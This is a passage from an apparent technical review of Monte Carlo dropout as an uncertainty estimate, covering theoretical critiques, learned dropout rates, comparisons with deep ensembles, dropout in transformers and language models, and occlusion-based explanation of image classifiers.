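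In their derivation, Gal and Ghahramani assume layers with many hidden units and replace each exact weight value with a very narrow Gaussian around it. If the Gaussian's width goes to zero, as in real dropout, the KL divergence goes to infinity. So they stop at a width so small that a computer would treat it as zero, which leaves a large constant that doesn't affect training.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, object to this step because dropout's $q$ puts all its probability where the prior puts none. Ghahramani also co-authored the original argument. For example, a Gaussian over a flat surface gives zero probability to any single line across it, because the line has no area. If a second distribution lies entirely on that line, the KL divergence between the two is undefined. Hron and colleagues show that the narrow-Gaussian repair can be made rigorous,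 as can a later one that puts all weights on a fine grid. Once they subtract a constant that grows without limit, both repairs lead to the same objective, the quasi-KL divergence, whose gradients are the ones dropout training already uses.

The quasi-KL repair saves the training objective, but the objective no longer gives a lower bound on the probability of the data under the whole model. Standard variational inference provides that bound, so people can also use its objective to choose settings of the prior. Hron and colleagues suggest that the missing bound may be why users of dropout have to find those settings by trial and error on held-out data.

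The related theory in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) has a more serious defect. It interprets Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by random noise instead of switching them off, as Bayesian inference with a prior that is uniform on the logarithm of each weight's size. Hron and colleagues prove that this prior generally gives a posterior with infinite total probability, so $q$ has no valid distribution to approximate.

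Even where the derivation holds, it shows only that training looks for the best $q$ in the dropout family. That $q$ may still approximate the posterior poorly, and most of the dispute is about how poorly.

### Finitely many weight settings

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, argue that dropout's $q$ has the wrong shape. For example, if training has set a model's two weights to 3 and 2, and dropout can switch off each weight separately, $q$ contains four settings: (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). With $p = 0.5$, each has a probability of one quarter. Even if the data showed beyond doubt that the first weight is close to 3, $q$ would still put half of its probability on settings where that weight is 0.

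The four peaks in this example come from the method, since dropout would produce four even if the posterior had a single smooth peak. If the posterior had two peaks, say at (3, 2) and (2, 3), dropout could not represent both, because it has only one trained setting and copies of it with weights set to zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues therefore call the peaks a "design artefact". They make a similar point about the dropout rate. At $p = 1$ all probability is on the trained setting and there is no spread, while at $p = 0$ every weight is always zero. Users choose a value in between by hand, often the one with the best accuracy, and the amount of spread depends on that choice.

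Their demonstration is a regression problem small enough to solve exactly. The true function is a sum of ten radial basis functions, which are bumps spaced evenly along the input axis, each weighted by a random draw from a standard Gaussian. The model has the same ten bumps, so it can match the true function exactly, and it is given the standard deviation of the observation noise (0.25). Dropout on the ten weights allows $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ settings. None of them was the true one, so dropout gave the true model a probability of 0. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to dropout's $q$ was therefore infinite, as it was for a single trained setting with no uncertainty. Five kinds of Gaussian approximation had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

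The zero probability that dropout gives the true weights is only a weak objection to it. A Gaussian also gives probability zero to any one exact setting, because it spreads its probability over infinitely many, and the positive values that Le Folgoc and colleagues report for the Gaussian fits are densities. The two differ in how they treat a small region around the true weights. A Gaussian gives every such region some probability, whereas dropout gives none to a region that contains none of its 1,024 points. The infinite divergence also doesn't show how close those points are to the truth, since it would stay infinite even if one of them were extremely close. The location of the points is a stronger objection. All of them except the fully active setting have at least one weight at exactly zero, regardless of the evidence about that weight.

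### A spread that doesn't shrink with data

The consequence for the size of the spread is easiest to see with one weight. Suppose the data follow $y = \beta x$ plus noise, and the model's output is $w x z$, where $z$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. With squared loss, the expected loss on one example is

$$p\,(y - wx)^2 + (1-p)\,y^2$$

Only the left part depends on $w$, so the best $w$ is the ordinary least-squares slope, which tends to $\beta$ as data accumulate. A pass then outputs $\beta x$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the standard deviation across passes is

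$$|\beta x|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The number of training examples doesn't appear in this formula. For $\beta = 2$, $x = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the passes return either 2 or 0 and the spread is 1, whether there are ten examples or a million. The exact Bayesian posterior spread, however, shrinks as the number of examples $N$ grows. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the squared inputs average 1 and the prior is very broad, the posterior spread at $x = 1$ is $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is about 0.32 for ten examples and 0.001 for a million.

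Weight decay at the strength the derivation prescribes doesn't help. With a prior variance of 1 and a least-squares slope of exactly 2, it changes the weight trained on $N$ examples to $2N/(N+1)$, which is the exact posterior mean. But the dropout spread then grows with the data, from 0.5 for one example to 0.91 for ten, because the penalty shrinks the weight less as $N$ increases.

Ian Osband raised the general objection in a 2016 note. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) correct an error in its derivation and keep the conclusion. They prove that, for any network, duplicating every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because the average loss stays the same and so the same weights minimise it. They admit that the result is "somewhat contrived", and exact copies arguably contain no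 new information. But they also trained a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units on growing amounts of data, and the dropout spread did not converge. The spread of an ensemble trained on resampled versions of the data behaved much more reasonably.

Osband and colleagues also analyse a linear network whose $d$ units together estimate one average. Without weight decay, the ratio of its spread to its mean output is

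$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{d\,p}}$$

At $p = 0.5$, this is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. So a wider layer can reduce the spread without adding any information about the world. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* (2022) proves that if a network trained with squared loss has an infinitely wide dropout layer, the optimised network has no variance on its training set.

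A spread of the wrong size can lead to bad decisions. Osband and colleagues consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward slightly more often. The agent makes each choice by drawing one plausible model and picking the option that looks better under it. With a reasonable posterior, it picks the worse option less often as evidence builds up, so its total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With dropout, the chance that the mask switches off every unit supporting the better option doesn't vanish with experience, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

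The dropout spread also grows with the size of the activations, which may have little to do with how much the network has learned about them. Suppose a model has two input features, each with its own weight and dropout variable, and only one feature is present in any example. The first has an estimated slope of 2, based on 1,000 examples, and the second has an estimated slope of 0.1, based on four. If $p = 0.5$ and the active feature has the value 1, the dropout spread is 1 for the first feature and 0.05 for the second. With noise of 1 and a broad prior, the Bayesian spreads are about 0.03 and 0.5, so dropout gives a much larger spread to the feature whose slope is known more precisely.

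Similarly, if a logit in the last layer of a classifier is the sum of activations $a_j$ times weights $w_j$, with dropout applied to the activations, its variance across masks is $p(1-p)\sum_j (w_j a_j)^2$. This formula has no term for how many training images resembled the input. An unfamiliar image that activates the units only weakly will have a small spread in its logits, though its probabilities may still vary noticeably, since weak activations also tend to leave the logits close together.

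### Learning the dropout rate

The most direct reply is to let the dropout rate vary. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept much of the criticism. They point out that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and that shrinking them far makes it fit the data badly. They call this a degeneracy and say that the dropout rate has to fall to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity. One can test many rates on held-out data, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers.

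Their method learns the rate by gradient descent along with the weights. If $r = 1 - p$ is the dropout rate of a layer with $K$ inputs, the KL term contains

$$\frac{l^2(1-r)}{2}\|\mathbf{M}\|^2 - K\,H(r)$$

where $H(r)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $r$. People can ignore this entropy when the rate is fixed, since it is then a constant. When the rate is free, the entropy pushes it towards 0.5, more strongly in wide layers. The whole KL term has a factor of $1/N$ in the loss, so its influence fades as data accumulate and the fit to the data pushes the rate down.

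Gradient descent also needs a smooth dependence on $r$, which an on/off switch doesn't have. Gal and colleagues therefore replace the switch during training with a number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to one of the ends:

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left(\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right)\right)$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $t$ is a small constant, and a $\tilde z$ near 1 means the unit is off. With $r = 0.2$, for example, $\tilde z$ exceeds 0.5 when $u$ exceeds 0.8, which happens in a fifth of the draws.

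A test of the method used networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on between 10 and 10,000 points from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1. As the data increased, the epistemic spread fell and the estimate of the noise approached its true value. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 for the smallest dataset and between 0.2 and 0.4 for the largest. The spread therefore moved in the right direction, but the dropout rates were still well above zero even with 10,000 points from a function as simple as a straight line.

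A learned dropout rate is also less arbitrary. *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021) put a dropout layer with a learned rate after every convolution, drew the starting rates at random between 0 and 0.5, and found that the rates converged to the same values wherever they started.

Even when the spread shrinks, it may shrink at the wrong speed. Osband and colleagues note that the method has no guarantee on its rate of convergence or its error relative to exact Bayesian inference. The one-weight model shows how large that error can be. The table uses the objective from *Concrete Dropout* with $x = 1$, noise and prior variances of 1, squared inputs that average 1, and a least-squares slope of 2.

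| Training examples | Spread, fixed rate of 0.5 | Spread, learned rate | Exact Bayesian spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.0002 | 0.30 |

The learned dropout rate collapses because switching off the only unit ruins the prediction, so training soon makes this extremely rare. Switching off one unit in a wide network harms the prediction much less, which is probably why the learned rates in the straight-line experiment stayed so high. In both cases, the rate depends on how well the network can predict without a unit as well as on how much information the data provide.

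### Approximate or merely useful?

Defenders can also point out that every practical variational method is an approximation. Le Folgoc and colleagues themselves say that the common choice of an independent Gaussian for each weight misses correlations between weights and so tends to underestimate uncertainty. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects dropout only because its $q$ has the wrong shape, but a weaker answer to Osband's objection. Dropout with a fixed rate has no width that training can adjust, whereas a Gaussian does, and in the one-weight model a Gaussian would reproduce the exact posterior at every sample size.

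*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) offers another defence, treating dropout noise as part of the prior instead of the posterior. A prior shouldn't change with the data, so a fixed dropout rate is natural, and the objection that the noise doesn't shrink with more data no longer applies. Le Folgoc and colleagues similarly interpret dropout as a prior belief that many weights are zero. This gives dropout training a Bayesian justification, but it undermines the use of the spread as a measure of posterior uncertainty. Fresh masks at prediction time would be draws from the prior, which the training data have not updated, combined with a single estimate of the weights.

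The spread may still be useful without any Bayesian justification. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) describes its use in active learning, where a partly trained network makes repeated dropout passes over unlabelled images, a person labels those with the largest spread, and training resumes. The paper cites studies in which this significantly improved image classifiers, but notes that most such work is academic and that its value for collecting real data has yet to be shown. Active learning depends only on how the spread ranks the images, not on its scale. In the one-weight model, the dropout spread and the Bayesian spread are both proportional to $|x|$, so they rank any two inputs the same way however much data there is. In the model with two features, however, the dropout ranking is reversed. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether the ranking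 will be good for a particular network and dataset.

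## How well do dropout uncertainty estimates hold up in experiments?

Dropout uncertainty has a mixed record in experiments. It usually gives some indication of which predictions are wrong, and it detects some kinds of unfamiliar input. But it can be close to zero far from the training data, where it should be high. Deep ensembles usually do better. Much of the justification for dropout uncertainty no longer applies to large language models, because developers often train them without dropout.

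### What a good estimate should do

A good uncertainty estimate should be higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. To test this with selective prediction, researchers rank the test inputs by uncertainty, withhold the most uncertain ones and plot the error rate on the rest. Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 100 images wrong, and 15 of those are among the 25 most uncertain. Withholding these 25 leaves 5 errors in 75 images, so the error rate falls from 20% to 6.7%. The curve depends only on the ranking, so doubling every score would not change it.

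The estimate should also rise as inputs become less like the training data. For classifiers, the usual test is to mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and measure how well the estimate separates them, for example with the AUROC.

Finally, the model should be well calibrated. The usual measure for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$:

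$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

If half of the predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 85% of the time, and the other half have an average confidence of 0.65 and are right 61% of the time, the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.07$. For numerical outputs, researchers instead check coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals, which should be 95% for 95% intervals.

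A low ECE is limited evidence that dropout uncertainty is reliable, because ECE is calculated from the averaged probabilities alone and leaves out the spread between passes. Grefsrud and colleagues also point out that typical inputs dominate any average over a whole test set, so outliers barely affect such measures.

### Gaps and extrapolation in regression

The simplest way to test how dropout uncertainty responds to missing data is to leave a gap in the training data. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) generated 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, with none between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, applying dropout to both at a rate of 0.15. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a small Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior.

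The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network widened in the gap in the data and beyond its ends. The dropout interval had nearly the same width everywhere. Retraining from four different random starts changed the fitted curve, but each time the spread stayed nearly constant across inputs. A test with two inputs gave the same result, even though the dropout network had 10,000 training points and the Gaussian process only 500. The dropout network's predictions were badly wrong in the region without data, but their spread was no larger there than elsewhere.

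When Djupskås and colleagues pooled the predictions of networks trained from different random starts, the interval did widen where data were missing. Training makes the networks' predictions similar where there are data, but they can differ elsewhere. The pooled interval resembled the Bayesian ones even more closely when the researchers trained the networks without dropout, so the expected shape came from the random starts, not the dropout masks.

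The original paper on Monte Carlo dropout seems to show the opposite. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then extended the predictions well past the last measurement. None of the models continued the seasonal cycle correctly. With ReLU units, however, the spread of the dropout predictions grew with distance from the data, much as it did for a Gaussian process. With tanh units, whose output stays between −1 and 1, the spread was bounded, and so small that Gal and Ghahramani plotted eight standard deviations on each side of the mean instead of two.

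Both results can hold because the spread can grow with distance without responding to missing data. Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU network eventually becomes linear in any direction, so each thinned network eventually follows its own straight line. If the slopes of these lines have a standard deviation of 0.1, the slopes alone contribute 0.1 to the spread one unit from where the lines meet, and 1 ten units away. Tanh units level off, which limits how much changing the mask can change the output. In a gap between data points, the activations are probably about as large as they are on either side, and so is the spread. Gal and Ghahramani attribute the difference between ReLU and tanh to the different Gaussian processes that the two kinds of network approximate. But if that correspondence held closely, the spread should also have widened in the gap, as Djupskås and colleagues say they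 expected.

The flat spread may not occur in every network. Djupskås and colleagues used small networks and one dropout rate. They also did not apply dropout to the input layer, although the Bayesian derivation requires it before every weight layer. They call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method outright.

Gal and Ghahramani also had more favourable results on data similar to the training data. They compared dropout with two specialised methods for Bayesian networks on ten standard regression datasets, using the log-likelihood, which is higher when predictions are accurate and have a suitable amount of uncertainty. Dropout scored best on all ten. On Boston house prices, setting the dropout rate to zero lowered the log-likelihood from −2.46 to −2.59, so dropout contributed to the score. But they had also tuned the constant noise term on held-out data, and the log-likelihood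 doesn't separate better predictions from better uncertainty. The result therefore doesn't show that the spread was larger for inputs where the predictions were less accurate.

Gal and Ghahramani also trained a simulated agent to collect rewards, using a fresh dropout mask for each decision. Its average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by occasionally choosing a random action took 175. But the dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani attribute to its continued random moves. This fits the objection by Osband and colleagues that an agent explores needlessly if the spread of its predictions doesn't shrink with experience.

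### Classifiers far from their training data

Those tests mostly concern numerical outputs. A classifier also has a softmax, which can almost eliminate the spread between passes far from the data, where it should be largest. Suppose the gap between two logits grows in proportion to distance from the data, and the slope has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across masks. At distance 1, passes one standard deviation on either side of the mean have gaps of 0.8 and 1.2, which give the top class probabilities of 0.69 and 0.77. At distance 10, the gaps are 8 and 12, ten times as far apart, but both probabilities are above 0.999.

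An early test that found this kind of failure is by Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. They trained classifiers on handwritten 0s and 1s and then mixed an image $x^0$ of a 0 with an image $x^1$ of a 1:

$$t\,x^1 + (1-t)\,x^0, \qquad -1 \le t \le 2$$

At $t = 0.5$ the image is an even blend of the 0 and the 1. At $t = 2$ it is twice the image of the 1 minus the image of the 0, which is unlike any training image. Dropout gave high predictive entropy near the even blend but low entropy for $t$ below 0 or above 1, while a Gaussian process gave high uncertainty in both regions. Dropout nevertheless detected the digits 2 to 9, which were also missing from the training data. A real 5 probably has some features of each class, whereas an image with $t = 2$ has exaggerated features of a 1.

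Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in two Bayesian neural networks. They trained one of them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but more accurate way to sample from the posterior, so a better approximation to the posterior would not necessarily solve the problem. In their theoretical analysis, they credit the Gaussian process's success to its kernel. Unlike an ordinary network, the kernel directly measures how similar a new input is to the training examples.

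They also trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and showed it images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Averaging 20 dropout passes improved on the plain network, but many of the unfamiliar images still received confident predictions. Some of these predictions are less worrying than others, since CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks, for example, and CIFAR-10 has a truck class.

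Grefsrud and colleagues (2025) examined the same issue on synthetic data, where the true class probability was known at every point. Each input was a point on a plane, and the two classes overlapped at different distances from the centre. Most of the data lay within a radius of 30 in one dataset and 20 in the other. They compared a dropout classifier with three other kinds of neural network and two nonparametric Bayesian models, using between 250 and 10,000 training points.

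Within the bulk of the data, all six methods were fairly well calibrated. At distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000, the dropout classifier gave one class a probability of about 1 with a standard deviation of about 0, while the Gaussian process gave a probability of about 0.5 with high uncertainty. A calibration test on ordinary data would therefore not have revealed the failure. Some other network settings produced more uncertainty far from the data but mostly did worse on ordinary inputs. Deep ensembles had almost the same problem, though replacing ReLU with tanh sometimes helped them. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their three simple datasets, but the failure is what one would expect from the theorem by Hein and colleagues.

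### Comparison with deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random initial weights. Users average the networks' outputs and measure their disagreement with the same formulas they use for dropout passes. An ensemble of five takes five times as much training as a single network but needs only five passes per prediction.

Most of the recent comparisons favour ensembles over Monte Carlo dropout. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds, and tested them on ordinary images, corrupted images and photographs of house numbers. Deep ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than dropout, and better at flagging the house numbers as out-of-distribution. In a test on classifying movie reviews in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), an ensemble had the best overall results, even though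 its members shared one pretrained language model to save computation and differed only in the classifier on top. Dropout improved only out-of-distribution detection. *VOLTA* (2026) reviews earlier work with a similar outcome, including a 2022 comparison in which ensembles were best at separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

The usual explanation is that thinned networks resemble one another too much. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) attributes this analysis to Durasov and colleagues (2021), and *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) credits Fort and colleagues (2020) with a similar argument. All dropout passes use the same trained weights and so share many errors. If the errors of single predictions average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$, the error of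 the average of $T$ predictions has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{T}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, even 100 dropout passes reduce the variance by only about 10%. With $\rho = 0.3$, five networks reduce it by 56%. These correlations are only illustrative, but they show why averaging a few separate networks can reduce variance more than averaging many dropout masks.

Some recent results favour dropout. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained networks to predict the outcome of simulated car-bumper crashes. An ensemble of ten had a mean error of 2.89%, compared with 4.50% for a dropout network with learned rates. But the ensemble's intervals contained the true value less than half as often as they should have, while the dropout intervals achieved full coverage with a tenth as much training. Full coverage helps users who need a safe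 range, but intervals can also achieve it by being wider than necessary, and the study describes the dropout estimates as conservative, though well calibrated.

*The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compared dropout with an ensemble for detecting heart murmurs in noisy recordings, and found that the better-calibrated method depended on the network. The ensemble had the lower average ECE on one network (0.314, against 0.328 for dropout), and dropout had the lower on the other (0.210, against 0.222). Each ranking held for every type and level of noise. However, the methods differed by little more than 0.01, compared with about 0.1 between the networks. All four values are high enough that neither method made the probabilities trustworthy.

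*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) tested how well the variance ranked predictions by the size of their error. For dropout, the rank correlation was between about 0.21 and 0.45 across all conditions tested, which is useful but far from a dependable warning. An ensemble of five networks did better when the test data differed strongly from the training data, because its members then disagreed. Dropout was more robust when the ensemble members had converged on similar predictions, because its masks still produced some variation. This variation doesn't vanish as training succeeds, which helps in ranking predictions but makes the absolute size of the variance hard to interpret.

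The evidence from other fields is also divided. Ruijs and colleagues cite a study of soil measurements in which dropout gave wider and more reliable intervals on unfamiliar data than bootstrapping, which retrains a model on resampled data. They also cite a study on finding the direction of a signal, in which dropout intervals failed to reach the required coverage but conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set the width of intervals, reached it. Conformal methods can also be combined with dropout. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* used a conformal adjustment to correct dropout intervals that were noticeably miscalibrated.

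### Dropout rate and architecture

*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes dropout's poorer calibration largely to its dependence on the dropout rate. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) says that dropout is also sensitive to the network's architecture and often underestimates epistemic uncertainty.

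The dropout rate affects the spread more in some cases than in others. In the carbon dioxide experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The spread was larger for 0.2 at first but almost the same for both by the end of training, presumably because the weights had adapted to the noise. A network with many units can adapt this way, but in the one-weight model without weight decay, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 always increases the spread by a third, because $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.4$ and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3$.

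The calibration of dropout uncertainty estimates can depend on the network's architecture, even on the same data. Ruijs and colleagues applied dropout uncertainty to two image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. A version of VGG16 was more accurate but markedly overconfident, while GoogLeNet gave better-calibrated estimates.

### Dropout in transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Dropout can act on either. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) tested 19 transformers with about 4 million to 355 million parameters. They trained each model to label items as true or false. Half the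 items paired a factual question with a correct or incorrect answer, and the other half paired a description of an everyday event with a plausible or implausible continuation. They then ran 100 passes with several combinations of dropout rates.

With a dropout rate of 0.1 throughout, 10 of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. A version of RoBERTa specialised for question answering lost the most accuracy, falling from 73.5% to 49.7%, about the level of guessing. Caiado and Hahsler suggest that specialised training leaves a model with fewer redundant features, so random deletions do more damage. The table gives the average accuracy of all 19 models.

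| Attention rate | Feed-forward rate | Factual questions | Event continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

On the factual questions, heavy dropout hurt performance somewhat more when applied to the feed-forward layers than to the attention layers. Caiado and Hahsler also conclude that dropout harms memory much more than reasoning, because accuracy on the event continuations hardly changed. But even without dropout, the models scored about 0.5 on those items, the score expected from guessing, so they showed almost no ability that dropout could reduce.

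The study's test set is also small, at 200 items, so an accuracy of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.03. With a rate of 0.1, overall accuracy in the table fell by only 1.4 points on average, although the five worst-affected models together lost almost 60 points. The nine models that did not lose accuracy must therefore have gained nearly 4 points each on average. Adding noise to single passes would not normally help that much, so chance or some other difference between the runs may explain part of both the losses and the gains.

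More importantly, Caiado and Hahsler scored each pass separately and averaged the accuracies, whereas Monte Carlo dropout averages the probabilities first. If the correct label gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in three passes, the average accuracy is 67%, but the averaged probability is 0.7 and the prediction is correct. Standard Monte Carlo dropout might therefore have lost less accuracy. The study also measured how much accuracy varied between passes, but not whether predictions varied more for the items that a model got wrong. A model whose predictions never change between passes counts as perfectly stable on this measure, but its disagreement score cannot flag any errors. The results are a good reason to check accuracy before leaving dropout on, but they do not test the uncertainty estimate.

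### Language models trained without dropout

The largest models in that study are tiny by current standards, and many newer ones are trained without dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a recent trend of training very large language models without it. These models are often trained on each text only once, so there is less overfitting for dropout to prevent. In the paper's experiments, models trained without dropout predicted text better, scored higher on a grammar test, and answered questions better after further training.

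A user can still apply dropout at prediction time to a model trained without it, but the result has a different meaning. The variational argument no longer applies, because it depends on dropout training. The weights were not trained with units missing, so disagreement between passes may reflect damage from the masks as well as uncertainty about the answer. The user also has to choose a dropout rate, since there is no training rate to reuse, and a higher rate will usually give a larger spread. Further training with dropout on could adapt the model to the noise, but it would require more computation.

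Kim and colleagues avoid the Bayesian interpretation. Their method switches off random attention heads (parallel units) in a single attention layer. It uses 40 random patterns, each switching off 15% of the heads on average, and calculates the mutual information between the resulting predictions. They take a high value as a sign that the answer depends on a few particular heads, and they reduce the score when the predictions differ only in wording, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

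The experiments covered four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and used a selective-prediction score, which is higher when the estimate ranks wrong answers as more uncertain. In 10 of the 12 tests where the answer was in a text supplied with the question, the method matched or beat semantic entropy, a leading alternative that generates several answers and compares their meanings. However, the method's scores varied widely. On one set of questions with Llama-2-7B, it scored only 0.27, compared with 0.58 for simply using the probability of the whole answer.

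When the models answered from memory, the method scored between 0.66 and 0.78, while the plain answer probability, which needs only a single pass, scored between 0.70 and 0.78. Kim and colleagues had predicted this because recalled facts seem to be stored mainly in the feed-forward layers, which they did not mask.

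## How does masking parts of an input show what a prediction depends on?

Occlusion masks one part of the input at a time without changing the network, unlike Monte Carlo dropout, which varies the network while the input stays the same.

### The occlusion score

For an input $x$ and a class $c$, the occlusion score of part $i$ is

$$R_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $f_c$ is the network's output for class $c$ and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the same input with part $i$ replaced. A positive score means that the output fell, so the part supported the class. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, traces this formula to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who proposed it in 2008 for input features in general. It requires only the network's outputs. As Samek and colleagues point out, people can therefore apply it to any network,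 even one that they can only reach through an online service.

To make an importance map of an image, a practitioner takes these steps:

1. Choose the class to explain. This is usually the predicted class, but a photograph of a cat and a dog can have one map for each.
2. Choose the size of the patch that will cover part of the image, the step by which it will move, and the replacement value, such as grey.
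3. Run the full image through the network and record the output for the chosen class.
4. Place the patch in the top left corner, run the masked image through the network and subtract its output from the output for the full image.
5. Move the patch by one step and repeat until it has covered the whole image.
6. Draw the differences as colours over the image. If the patches overlap, each pixel can get the average score of the patches that covered it.

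The replacement value can strongly affect the result, and the next section deals with how to choose it.

For example, a network might give a photograph of a dog on grass a probability of 0.90 for "dog". Masking three parts in turn gives these scores:

| Masked part | Probability of "dog" | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| Face | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Ear | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Grass | 0.93 | −0.03 |

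The prediction depends heavily on the face and somewhat on the ear. The scores don't have to add up to the 0.90, because parts can have a combined effect or provide the same information.

The grass has a negative score because the probability of "dog" rose when the grass was masked. One possible reason is that grass supports another class. If the only other class is "sheep", masking the grass widens the gap between the two logits from $\ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20$ to $\ln(0.93/0.07) = 2.59$. The logit for "dog" may not have changed, since a fall of 0.39 in the logit for "sheep" would widen the gap by the same amount. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) similarly suggest in *Grad-CAM* that regions with negative scores may indicate other classes that the network could confuse with the chosen one. But a change of 0.03 in probability is so small that the masking patch itself could have caused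 it, for example by adding an edge to the image.

A network's probabilities add up to 1 whether or not a part of the input is masked, so that part's scores over all classes must add up to 0. The face has a score of 0.75 for "dog" and therefore −0.75 for all the other classes combined. Harbecke proposes requiring this of all explanation methods, because a part then can't appear to support every class at once.

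### The Pomeranian and the car

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced occlusion for convolutional image classifiers to test whether a network locates the object in an image or only uses the surroundings. Their network had eight layers and had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million photographs. They moved a grey square over three test images and recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label at each position. They also recorded the activity of one feature map, a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different places. For each image, they chose the fifth-layer map that responded most strongly to the full picture.

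One image showed a Pomeranian dog with a tennis ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The top label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and not the ball. The network had apparently detected both objects and given more weight to the evidence from the face.

In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. In another image, which contained several objects, the strongest feature map picked out faces, while the correct class depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps, so the strongest one may not influence the output most. Someone who looked only at the strongest feature map would have wrongly concluded that the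 network recognised the car by its text.

Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network locates objects, since hiding the object greatly reduced the probability of the correct class. That is convincing for these three images, but Zeiler and Fergus chose them as illustrations, so they can't show how often the network relies on the background instead. The drop in probability also doesn't rule out some contribution from the background.

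In another experiment, they used masking to study features inside the network. They covered the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and checked whether the internal features changed in the same direction in each picture. Their measure is lower when the changes are more consistent. In the fifth layer, it was between 0.067 and 0.079 for the eyes and nose and 0.107 for random parts of the dog, which suggests that the layer represents these facial parts similarly across dogs. In the seventh layer, the values were about 0.07 for all parts, including the random ones.

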